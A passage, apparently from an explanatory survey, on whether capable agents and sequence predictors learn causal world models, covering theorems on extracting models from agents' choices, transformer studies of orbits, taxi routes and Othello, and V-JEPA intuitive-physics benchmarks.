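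The full proof repeats this for every variable while holding the others fixed. It starts with the direct causes of the utility, then moves to their causes, and so on back through the graph. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that an agent able to control the utility despite disturbances must know how the utility's causes affect it, and then how earlier causes affect those.

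We can extract the model by watching only the agent's one decision. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who prescribes pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases that nobody can observe directly. If we can treat each disease, we can infer from changes in the doctor's prescribing how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a choice between two options and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent picked at random whenever the worse option fell within its permitted regret. With a permitted regret of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the options, the method correctly identified which variable caused the other in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. So the method tolerates fairly mediocre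 agents. The test is not evidence about trained networks, because they calculated the agent's choices from the true environment.

### How much the theorem assumes

The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and with all their mixtures, which is a far wider range than any doctor or robot faces. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, since an agent with one option that is always best doesn't need to learn this. Extracting the causal model from the agent also requires knowing its utility function.

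"Almost all environments" excludes those with finely tuned probabilities. For example, a variable may affect how widely an outcome varies but not its average. Changing that variable might never change the best decision, so the agent's choices would not reveal its effect. Such cases have probability zero in the same sense as the exceptions to the causal hierarchy theorem. That is less reassuring for a system that somebody tuned on purpose, such as the thermostat.

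The theorem also assumes that the agent is told which intervention has occurred. This assumption makes the conclusion stronger. An agent that copes without being told could do equally well when told, by ignoring the message, so any knowledge that the easier task requires is also necessary for the harder one. However, fewer agents will succeed at the harder task. If nothing the sailor can see shows that the needle has jammed, the sailor cannot match the best rule for a jammed needle. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could plan without being told, by treating shifts as interventions and continually estimating both the state and the shift.

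For robots, the most serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment. Sailing does not change the weather, and labelling a photograph does not change what is in it, but a robot moves the objects around it. Richens and Everitt made this assumption to simplify their proofs and expected that someone could remove it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proving that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model even when their actions change their surroundings. Their algorithm extracts the model from optimal policies and can use causal knowledge the analyst already has. They also identify conditions under which an analyst can recover the full causal model from a single robust agent and use it to derive the best policies for other agents in the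 same environment. A related paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car, which takes up space in a lane and so changes how other people drive.

None of this removes the limits on what can be learned from data. Richens and Everitt consider a classifier that has to infer a cause from its effect, such as a disease from a symptom. To cope both when the disease becomes more common and when something else changes the symptom, the classifier must have learned that the disease causes the symptom. As with X and Y, records alone can't establish which causes which, so no training method that relies only on them can guarantee a classifier that handles both changes. Examples of symptoms from the changed population can in principle establish the direction, even without diagnoses.

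The theorem therefore makes Pearl's old claim precise. An agent this broadly robust must have a causal model, but the theorem does not show whether a given training method will produce one.

### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Many agents, like the *Frostbite* player who decides to aim for the lowest score, face changing goals in a fixed environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for such agents.

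Here the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can fully see the current one. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed transition probability P. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible changes such as breaking a cup for good. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, on every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

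To extract the model, we again look for a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose that a robot's pull opens a sticky drawer with probability P, and that the robot can always push the drawer shut and try again. We give it a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a blue button and then open the drawer at most k times in 10 pulls, or press a red button and then open it more than k times. The robot cannot influence whether a pull works, so the best button to press depends only on which result is more likely.

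If P is 0.3, the chance of more than two successes is 0.62, so the robot presses red when k = 2. The chance of at most three successes is 0.65, so it presses blue when k = 3. Richens and colleagues estimate P by subtracting one half from the value of k at the switch and dividing by the number of pulls, which here gives (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With 100 pulls, the switch comes at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295.

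A goal with m pulls has depth 2m + 1, because each pull involves getting back to the drawer and then a result, and the button adds one more step. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two results have similar chances. For any agent that meets the conditions, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. So the agent's knowledge of such a transition must become more accurate as it handles longer goals. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent (δ = 0.9) still has an error of at most 0.022 if it does so for goals up to depth 10,001.

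The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could meet every condition of the theorem and still treat the event as impossible. Reducing the bound to a tenth of P would take a depth of about 22,000. Since most accidents are rare, an agent could be very competent by this standard without having learned how they happen.

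Agents with only immediate goals need no such model. Richens and colleagues proved that if every goal concerns only the next state, even an optimal agent's choices can't be used to bound any transition probability. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. For instance, if all actions have the same effect, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. This result is consistent with Brooks's view that robots can act well without a model, as long as they only need to react.

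The model that this theorem guarantees also contains less causal information than the one for changed environments. It covers the effects of the agent's actions, and since the agent sees the whole state, a hidden factor such as ice cannot confound them. But it does not determine which variables cause which within the same moment. If the state includes both the air pressure and the needle's position, the same transition probabilities can fit both a model in which pressure moves the needle and one in which the needle changes the pressure. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

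### Agents that fail at some goals

Real agents do well on many goals and fail completely on others. Richens and colleagues tested whether the extraction still works for such agents, using a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random actions, with ten agents for each length. Every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the extraction still worked. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.031 with goals up to depth 300. For agents trained on 500 steps, it stayed above 0.15 at every depth.

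These agents learned an explicit model and planned with it. The extraction method had access only to their choices, so the experiment tests the method fairly. It does not show whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that if an agent's regret is low on average over the test goals, the extracted probabilities are accurate on average, even if the agent acts partly at random. The paper also covers agents that see only part of the state. Their choices are no longer enough to recover the transition probabilities, but their memories must still separate histories that call for clearly different predictions. A robot that saw someone put the keys in the left-hand drawer must end up in a different internal state from one that saw them go into the right-hand drawer, even if the two robots now have identical views. This holds only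 if success at the test goals depends on the difference.

Nayebi proved that even an agent that is optimal on all the test goals need not be able to answer counterfactual questions, because different counterfactual models can have the same transition probabilities. For example, the two weather models have the same transition probabilities but gave different chances, one in eight and one in ten, for the same past storm.

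### A model in the choices, but perhaps not in the network

Someone could calculate the transition probabilities from an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, even if they aren't written down anywhere inside the agent. For example, an agent could consist of an enormous table listing the best action for every history and goal. The theorem would apply to this agent, and the extraction would work on it, but no entry in the table would give the sticky drawer's P. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model for planning or anything else. Finding out whether a particular network stores the environment's dynamics in a compact form that people can read requires examining the network's internal activity.

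Extraction from choices works on systems whose internals are private, but the number of questions it needs grows quickly with the number of states. The 20-state environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 tries per goal, a search that halves the range of k each time needs about seven questions for each probability, or about 14,000 in total. A room with 20 objects that can each be in ten places has 10²⁰ states. The method also needs a list of states to start from, which a camera does not provide.

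It is also unclear which existing systems the theorems cover. Neither Richens and Everitt nor Richens and colleagues measured a deployed system's regret or failure rate across the necessary range of shifts or goals. A high average benchmark score does not show that a system meets the theorems' conditions, because the benchmark may contain few long goals and few of the choices that would reveal a wrong probability. Failure does not prove that an agent lacks a model either, since the agent may have an accurate model but plan badly.

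### Certifying one transition at a time

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against seeking a guarantee over all goals. They prove that if an agent bases its actions on the current state and is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 it violates the bound on some goal, though possibly a very deep one. A single badly learned transition can break a worst-case guarantee, even if the agent almost never needs that transition.

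They therefore certify transitions separately. For each one, they give the agent a choice between achieving it exactly r times in n tries and achieving it exactly r + 1 times, and they repeat this for each value of r. Every choice narrows the range in which the probability could lie if the agent's failure rate were at most δ. If the true probability falls within the final range, they certify the transition, and the estimate taken from the agent's choices then has an error of at most

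1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.037 for P = 0.5 and 0.007 for P = 0.01. Because 0.007 is smaller than 0.01, the method can confirm that an agent has learned about a rare event. Longer goals (larger n) shrink only the first term, because the second depends on how often the agent fails.

Lu and colleagues tried the method in a simulated maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a near-optimal route. It behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. As in the 20-state experiment, the agent planned with a model learned from its own experience, so its competence necessarily depended on that model's accuracy.

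Certification requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or logs. People can therefore use it to audit an agent's knowledge only in settings they already understand. Lu and colleagues also proved that this check against reality is necessary. When an agent performs badly, an observer can construct a false model of the world in which its choices would have been good. An observer who assumed the agent was competent and worked backwards from its choices could end up with that false model.

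## How a sequence predictor can be accurate without learning the mechanism

The theorems about capable agents apply to agents with goals. A network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence has no goals, so the theorems do not show that it must have learned the mechanism that produces the sequence. It may predict accurately without learning it. Early in the seventeenth century, for example, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict a planet's position without knowing what moved it. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. His law also explains the tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not describe.

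A predictor can be accurate with even less knowledge than Kepler had. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

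Vafa and colleagues found a less extreme case in Manhattan. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of taxi rides. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. A network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of new trips. This fell to 69% when random legal detours replaced 1% of its turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. A network trained on random walks through the streets still gave valid directions for 97% of trips when detours replaced half its turns. The shortest routes, like the expert recordings of Push-T, had covered too few situations.

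### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The group then studied planetary motion, where the mechanism is known exactly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the star and planets every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into symbols, or tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

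On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between readings. Repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998, measured against always guessing the average position in its orbit. The transformer's squared error was still some 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

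Under Newton's laws, a planet's motion depends on its state, here the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². To test whether the network had learned anything like these laws, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output forces, which means they trained it further on a small amount of new data. They first gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. It predicted the force poorly at the remaining points, even though gravity always pulls a planet straight towards the sun and the input included both positions.

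They next fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. Then they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions:

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
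| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't include distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true state to a simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar training cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions all five times, so the data and the formula search were good enough to find the law.

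All five formulas describe one fine-tuned network at different random points, and one network computes one function. Their disagreement is therefore better evidence that no short formula fits the network's predictions than that the network holds five laws. Vafa and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Still, none of the formulas resembles the law of gravity, and the formula from a network retrained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, m₁/eʳ, was no better.

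They also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models in 2025. Each model received a planet's trajectory and ten force values and had to fill in the remaining force values. Most results were poor, though the prompt did not identify the values as forces.

### What a network learns from a few examples

Force is only one function of the state, so Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to test for the state itself. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to learn when its data fit several. A few examples always fit many patterns, so how a network extends them to new cases shows which patterns it tends to learn.

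Their simplest test involves a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The network sees only the list of moves. After pretraining it to predict the next move, the experimenter does the following:

1. Choose the state to test for, here the walker's position.
2. Give each position a label of 0 or 1 at random, and label 100 lists of moves according to where they end.
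3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and have it label lists that it has not seen.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy of the network, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the predicted labels for pairs of lists across all the repetitions.

"Stay, right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so a network that has learned about positions should label them alike every time. If φ(x) is the state that a list x leads to and m(x) is the network's label for it, the two measures are

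same-state score = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

different-state score = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Vafa and colleagues rescale the same-state and different-state scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A network has to do well on both, because giving every list the label 0 gets a perfect same-state score, and labeling every list at random gets a good different-state score.

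They applied the same procedure to Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's. The network receives only the list of squares played, and the state is the whole board. The table compares pretrained networks with networks that started the small tasks from random weights. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward.

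| Network and setting | Same-state score, untrained → pretrained | Different-state score, untrained → pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five positions | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 |
| LSTM, five positions | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| LSTM, Othello | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |

All the pretrained networks chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. On the line, scores fell as Vafa and colleagues added positions, and the transformer did worse than the four other designs they tried. On Othello, pretraining did not change the transformer's same-state score and lowered its different-state score. However, the Othello scores come from a narrow set of games, 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders. Vafa and colleagues chose these so that a network could not succeed merely by noticing which squares had been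 played.

A continuous version of the probe gave a similar result for orbits. The small tasks were linear functions of the Newtonian state, but the network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

Despite these scores, pretraining appears to have taught the Othello transformer something about the board. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three questions whose answers depend only on the board. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on which colour has more discs, from 86% to 97% on whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on a question about the edge squares.

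Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better probe scores transferred better to these questions, but they report the correlations without their signs. Recalculated from the published scores, using the paper's ratio of the same-state score to one minus the different-state score, the correlations with accuracy are negative, at about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. A single untrained network with a near-perfect different-state score and poor accuracy accounts for much of the negative correlation. The Othello results therefore give no reason to use the probe to predict which network will adapt best.

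The probe better shows what the networks track instead of the full state. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, while position 1 rules out "left" and position 5 rules out "right". Two different Othello boards can also allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

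They then split the different-state score according to whether the two boards allow the same moves. The transformer scored 0.46 when they do and 0.63 when they don't, and all five designs scored lower when the moves matched, in both settings. The networks therefore tend to group situations by which moves are legal next. However, other researchers have read the board from inside Othello networks and changed the networks' moves by editing that internal board.

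Predicting moves further ahead does require knowing whether the walker is at position 2 or 4. A transformer doesn't need to keep a running record of the position, because it can recompute it from the full list of moves at every step. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token training therefore puts no pressure on a transformer to compress its history into a state.

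Their remedy is to train the network to predict its next internal summary, as well as the next token, using only the present summary and the next token. They prove that if the network makes both predictions perfectly, the summary must contain everything in the history that helps to predict the future. On the taxi data, they trained for six passes instead of one. An ordinary transformer then treated two routes to the same place alike in 65% of cases, and their version did so in 71%. When detours replaced three-quarters of the turns, 85% of the ordinary transformer's trips were valid, compared with 95% for their version. A transformer trained to predict several turns ahead also reached 95%, but it treated routes to the same place alike in only 64% of cases, so robustness to detours doesn't depend entirely on merging routes correctly. The reconstructed map still contained some false streets.

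### Whether fine-tuning erased the forces

The force experiment and the inductive bias probe both alter the network before measuring it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and argued that altering the network caused the failure. They left a 109-million-parameter orbit transformer unchanged and trained a linear probe to predict the force from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw input reached only 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force easier to predict linearly. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05.

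Internò and colleagues traced the damage to the network's deeper layers, where fine-tuning had weakened the encoding of speed and distance. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This criticism applies to the test on our solar system, which has only one sun, but not to the symbolic regressions, for which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on stars of many masses.

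The unaltered network did not yield the full form of Newton's law either. The best formula for the probe's output added 0.1/r² to a leftover sine term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. The formula does not multiply the inverse-square term by either mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies it by both. Two simpler candidate formulas had no inverse-square term.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. A linear probe on a frozen network shows what someone could read from it, while fine-tuning shows what the network builds on when it learns something new. If fine-tuning on a few force labels erases the network's information about force, the network does not readily build on that information. This matters to an engineer who plans to adapt a pretrained network. The frozen probe is better for finding out what the network represented before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning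 can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the correlation with the true energy from 0.21 to 0.71 in a supernova simulation that none of their networks had learned to predict well.

Different training can make force somewhat easier to learn. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 orbits, then fine-tuned them with 25 force labels per orbit. They scored predicted directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 for a perfect match. A plain transformer averaged 0.34. The best of nine variants, which predicted positions relative to the star and also learned how its internal state should change as the planet moved, averaged 0.54. A constant error of 57 degrees would give the same score, which is a large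 error given that the force always points toward the star.

### Forces from two positions, ellipses from a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original transformer failed to learn gravity and attribute the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set it up. They first discuss the 7,000 coordinate bins. The transformer treats each bin as a token and represents it by a list of 768 numbers that start out random, so two neighbouring bins are at first as unrelated as two on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn from data which positions are close together.

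It learned this only roughly. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token had an R² of about 0.86. That readout turns a circular orbit into four fuzzy clouds. A map this poor would make it hard for the network to calculate a distance, let alone its inverse square. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store a better map in nonlinear form.

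In small experiments on simple oscillations, they measured how the error in the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, an equally good map with twice as many bins requires about 2.2 times as much data. Fewer bins give a better map but coarser positions.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors accumulate when the network takes its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits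 than tokens at every data size they tried.

Even so, a network that saw up to 100 past positions did not represent force precisely. The last change was to cut its context, the stretch of history it can see, to two positions. Newton's laws make two nearly sufficient. If x(t) is the planet's position and Δt is the time between readings, then for short intervals

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

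The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term is the bend gravity adds, where the acceleration a(t) is the force divided by the planet's mass. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1 and the readings are 0.2 apart, so the bend is 0.04. A network given only two positions has to compute this term to predict well.

With a context of two, a linear probe could read the force from the network with an R² of about 0.999, but the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse at only about 0.9. With a context of 100, the R² for the force dropped to about 0.9, while that for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation rose to about 0.998. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian, and they found a steady shift from one to the other at intermediate lengths.

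The labels are a little stronger than the evidence supports. Each network represents both kinds of quantity to some degree, and a linear probe can show that a quantity is readable from a network but not that the network uses it to make predictions. The task was also easier than the original one, because every orbit in Liu and colleagues' data has the same central mass. Acceleration therefore depends only on position, and the network never had to learn how mass enters the law. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varies and is not in the input. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not the strength of the star's pull, so a network trained on that data would need at least three positions. Choosing the right context length therefore takes some knowledge of the law that the network is supposed to discover.

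### The better forecaster can be the less mechanistic network

The long-context network also forecast more accurately. Fitting an ellipse to many past positions averages out their errors, whereas a network that steps forward from two positions carries any error in them into every later step. Comparing the two networks by forecast error on ordinary orbits would therefore select the one that represents force less precisely. Training rewards lower prediction error and most benchmarks measure it, so neither can be relied on to favour a network that has learned the mechanism.

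Christou and colleagues found a similar mismatch between forecast accuracy and physical consistency. They measured how much the angular momentum drifted in each network's predicted orbits, since it stays constant in a real orbit. Adding a component that computes each body's next movement from its distance and motion relative to the others cut the squared position error from 0.20 to 0.06 (in units of the Earth–sun distance squared), but increased the drift from 0.45 to 0.61. That network had the lowest error on ordinary orbits. A different variant did best on very elongated orbits and on much longer forecasts, although its drift on ordinary orbits was even higher, at 0.73. Neither forecast error nor drift on ordinary orbits therefore showed which network would do best on harder cases.

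A mechanism should be most useful after an intervention. Suppose that a spacecraft in orbit briefly fires its engine. Two positions after the burn, the input to a network with a context of two comes entirely from the new motion, and the network can continue as before, while a network with a context of 100 still has 98 positions from the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a mechanistic network would do better in situations radically unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

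The advantage would also depend on what had changed. If the star became twice as heavy, the two-position network would keep applying the old force, because its input would contain no information about the change. A longer record of the new orbit would contain that information, but training only on stars of one mass would not have required a network to learn to use it.

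## Models that predict in a latent space: tests of surprise and of long rollouts

The orbit networks had to predict only a few coordinates at a time. A video camera produces millions of brightness values every second, and a robot can ignore most of them, including those that record the exact flicker of leaves in the wind. AMI Labs, whose chairman is LeCun, argues that much real-world sensor data is unpredictable, and instead builds models that learn abstract representations of it. heise online's *Meta publishes V-Jepa 2* quotes LeCun's comment on Sora that "using pixel predictions is a terrible idea" for recognition or planning.

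V-JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture for video from LeCun's group at Meta, follows this principle. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe how it trains:

1. Hide a large block of the picture for the whole length of a clip.
2. Pass the visible part through an encoder, which turns it into a latent representation.
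3. Pass the whole clip through a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's.
4. Have a third network, the predictor, estimate the second encoder's representation of the hidden block.
5. Adjust the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

If the block hides a dog running over gravel, the predictor may be able to predict the dog and its direction, but not the position of each stone. The same error trains the encoder, so the encoder tends to keep what can be predicted and drop the rest. The slow-moving copy makes the encoder less likely to collapse, that is, to give every clip the same representation. LeJEPA's bell-shaped cloud prevents the same collapse.

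Meta trained V-JEPA on about two million videos and its successor, V-JEPA 2, on about 22 million samples, according to Xu and Cai's *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026). V-JEPA receives no actions, so it learns only by observing.

### From infants' gaze to prediction error

To test what infants expect objects to do, psychologists show them two nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out on the other side or never reappears. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, that scene presumably violated their expectations.

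Garrido and colleagues applied this violation-of-expectation test to V-JEPA without training it further. They encode the first frames of a video, have the predictor estimate the representation of the next ones, and measure how far this estimate is from the encoder's representation of the actual frames. They call this prediction error "surprise". V-JEPA passes a pair if its error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

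V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, a network that fills in missing pixels, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. Even a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of unique video scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. Lake and colleagues had left open whether engineers should build knowledge of objects into a machine. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a deep network can acquire such knowledge without having it built in.

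The scores varied a lot between properties. On IntPhys, a smaller version of V-JEPA reached 86% on whether objects continue to exist, compared with 51% for untrained networks. On GRASP, it reached 98% on whether objects need support, compared with 58%. But it did not significantly beat untrained networks on solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on solidity or gravity in InfLevel. V-JEPA therefore did worst where one object affects another, which is the part of commonsense physics closest to cause and effect. Garrido and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that such interactions are rare in the training videos and that a learner may have to handle objects to understand them.

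The headline scores are also optimistic, because Garrido and colleagues chose the length of the opening segment that gave each model its highest accuracy on each property. This treats the models equally, so the comparison is fair, but a user with a new kind of video would not know which length to choose.

### A harder benchmark and an unexpected way to pass it

Four months later, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,416 videos from a photorealistic game engine. It covers permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (an object keeps its shape and structure). The camera often moves, and objects stay out of sight for longer than in earlier tests.

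The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Changing course is possible only with the brick there, and rolling straight on only without it, so a model cannot pass by preferring one kind of motion.

| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
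| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |

V-JEPA fell from near-perfect to near chance, even though Bordes and colleagues report each model's best main-set result from about a dozen settings. People rated each video without seeing its partner. When the predictive models did this harder version of the task, they scored even closer to chance.

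The drop may come from limited memory, which Bordes and colleagues consider a notable explanation, so it does not prove that V-JEPA lacks expectations about objects. V-JEPA processes clips of about three or four seconds, whereas these videos last about ten, so it may lose track of a hidden object before the object should reappear. The older benchmark, IntPhys, also gives less support to latent prediction than Garrido and colleagues' comparison suggested, because Cosmos, which is trained to generate video, scored almost as high on it as V-JEPA 2.

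IntPhys 2 was difficult only briefly. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) reached 93.3% on it with four image encoders that had never trained on video. Each encoder turns every frame into a list of numbers, so a video traces a path through the space of possible lists. The method measures how irregular this path is, for instance how sharply it turns and how much its speed varies, and picks the video with the more irregular path as the impossible one.

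Internò and colleagues call the link between these paths and physics "purely statistical", and they do not claim that the encoders represent physics. But smoothness alone doesn't easily explain their result, because in the set with the brick, a program that always called the sharper turn impossible would be wrong half the time. The encoders must respond either to how the ball and the brick combine or to some other difference between the videos, and the score doesn't show which. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns more generally that a benchmark score does not fully separate sensitivity to physics from modelling of how videos change over time.

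### Whether the error follows the physics

Researchers often treat high error on impossible events as evidence that a model has learned some physics. *No Gaussian Required* (2026), for instance, replaces the real continuation of a clip with one from a different clip and divides the model's error on the replacement by its error on the real continuation. The paper interprets a ratio of 1 as meaning that the model's dynamics have no physical content, and higher ratios as better. But a model that always predicted no change would also get a high ratio, because the present moment of a clip usually resembles the next moment more than it resembles a moment from another clip. The paper also swaps the action, and such a model would fail that test because its predictions ignore the action.

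A better test varies the physics while keeping the motion the same. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the sphere either stops at platform height or keeps falling. They rendered 256 versions of these scenes and measured V-JEPA 2's average error:

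| Setting | Sphere stops at platform height | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Opening | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. Within each setting, both outcomes follow the same opening frames, so V-JEPA 2 makes the same prediction for both. Even with the platform there, that prediction was on average closer to the video of the sphere passing through the platform than to the video of it stopping. An experimenter who used only the scenes with an opening would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 had learned that unsupported objects fall.

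Using the error as an alarm also requires a threshold. Hristov and colleagues chose one using separate scenes, and it was right 53.9% of the time, with possible and impossible events weighted equally. Its accuracy was 80.7% over openings but only 27.1% on solid platforms. It flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every case in which a platform stopped the sphere.

Other changes unrelated to physical laws also affected the error. Hristov and colleagues replaced each short segment in videos of colliding and sliding objects with a single repeated frame. On average, the still versions had higher error than the originals, and shifting the colours of a whole segment lowered the error. These results come from a smaller V-JEPA 2 and a scoring method in which the encoder processes the later frames along with the earlier ones, so they may not apply to pure forecasting. The sphere experiment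 does not have this problem, but it covers only one family of simulated scenes.

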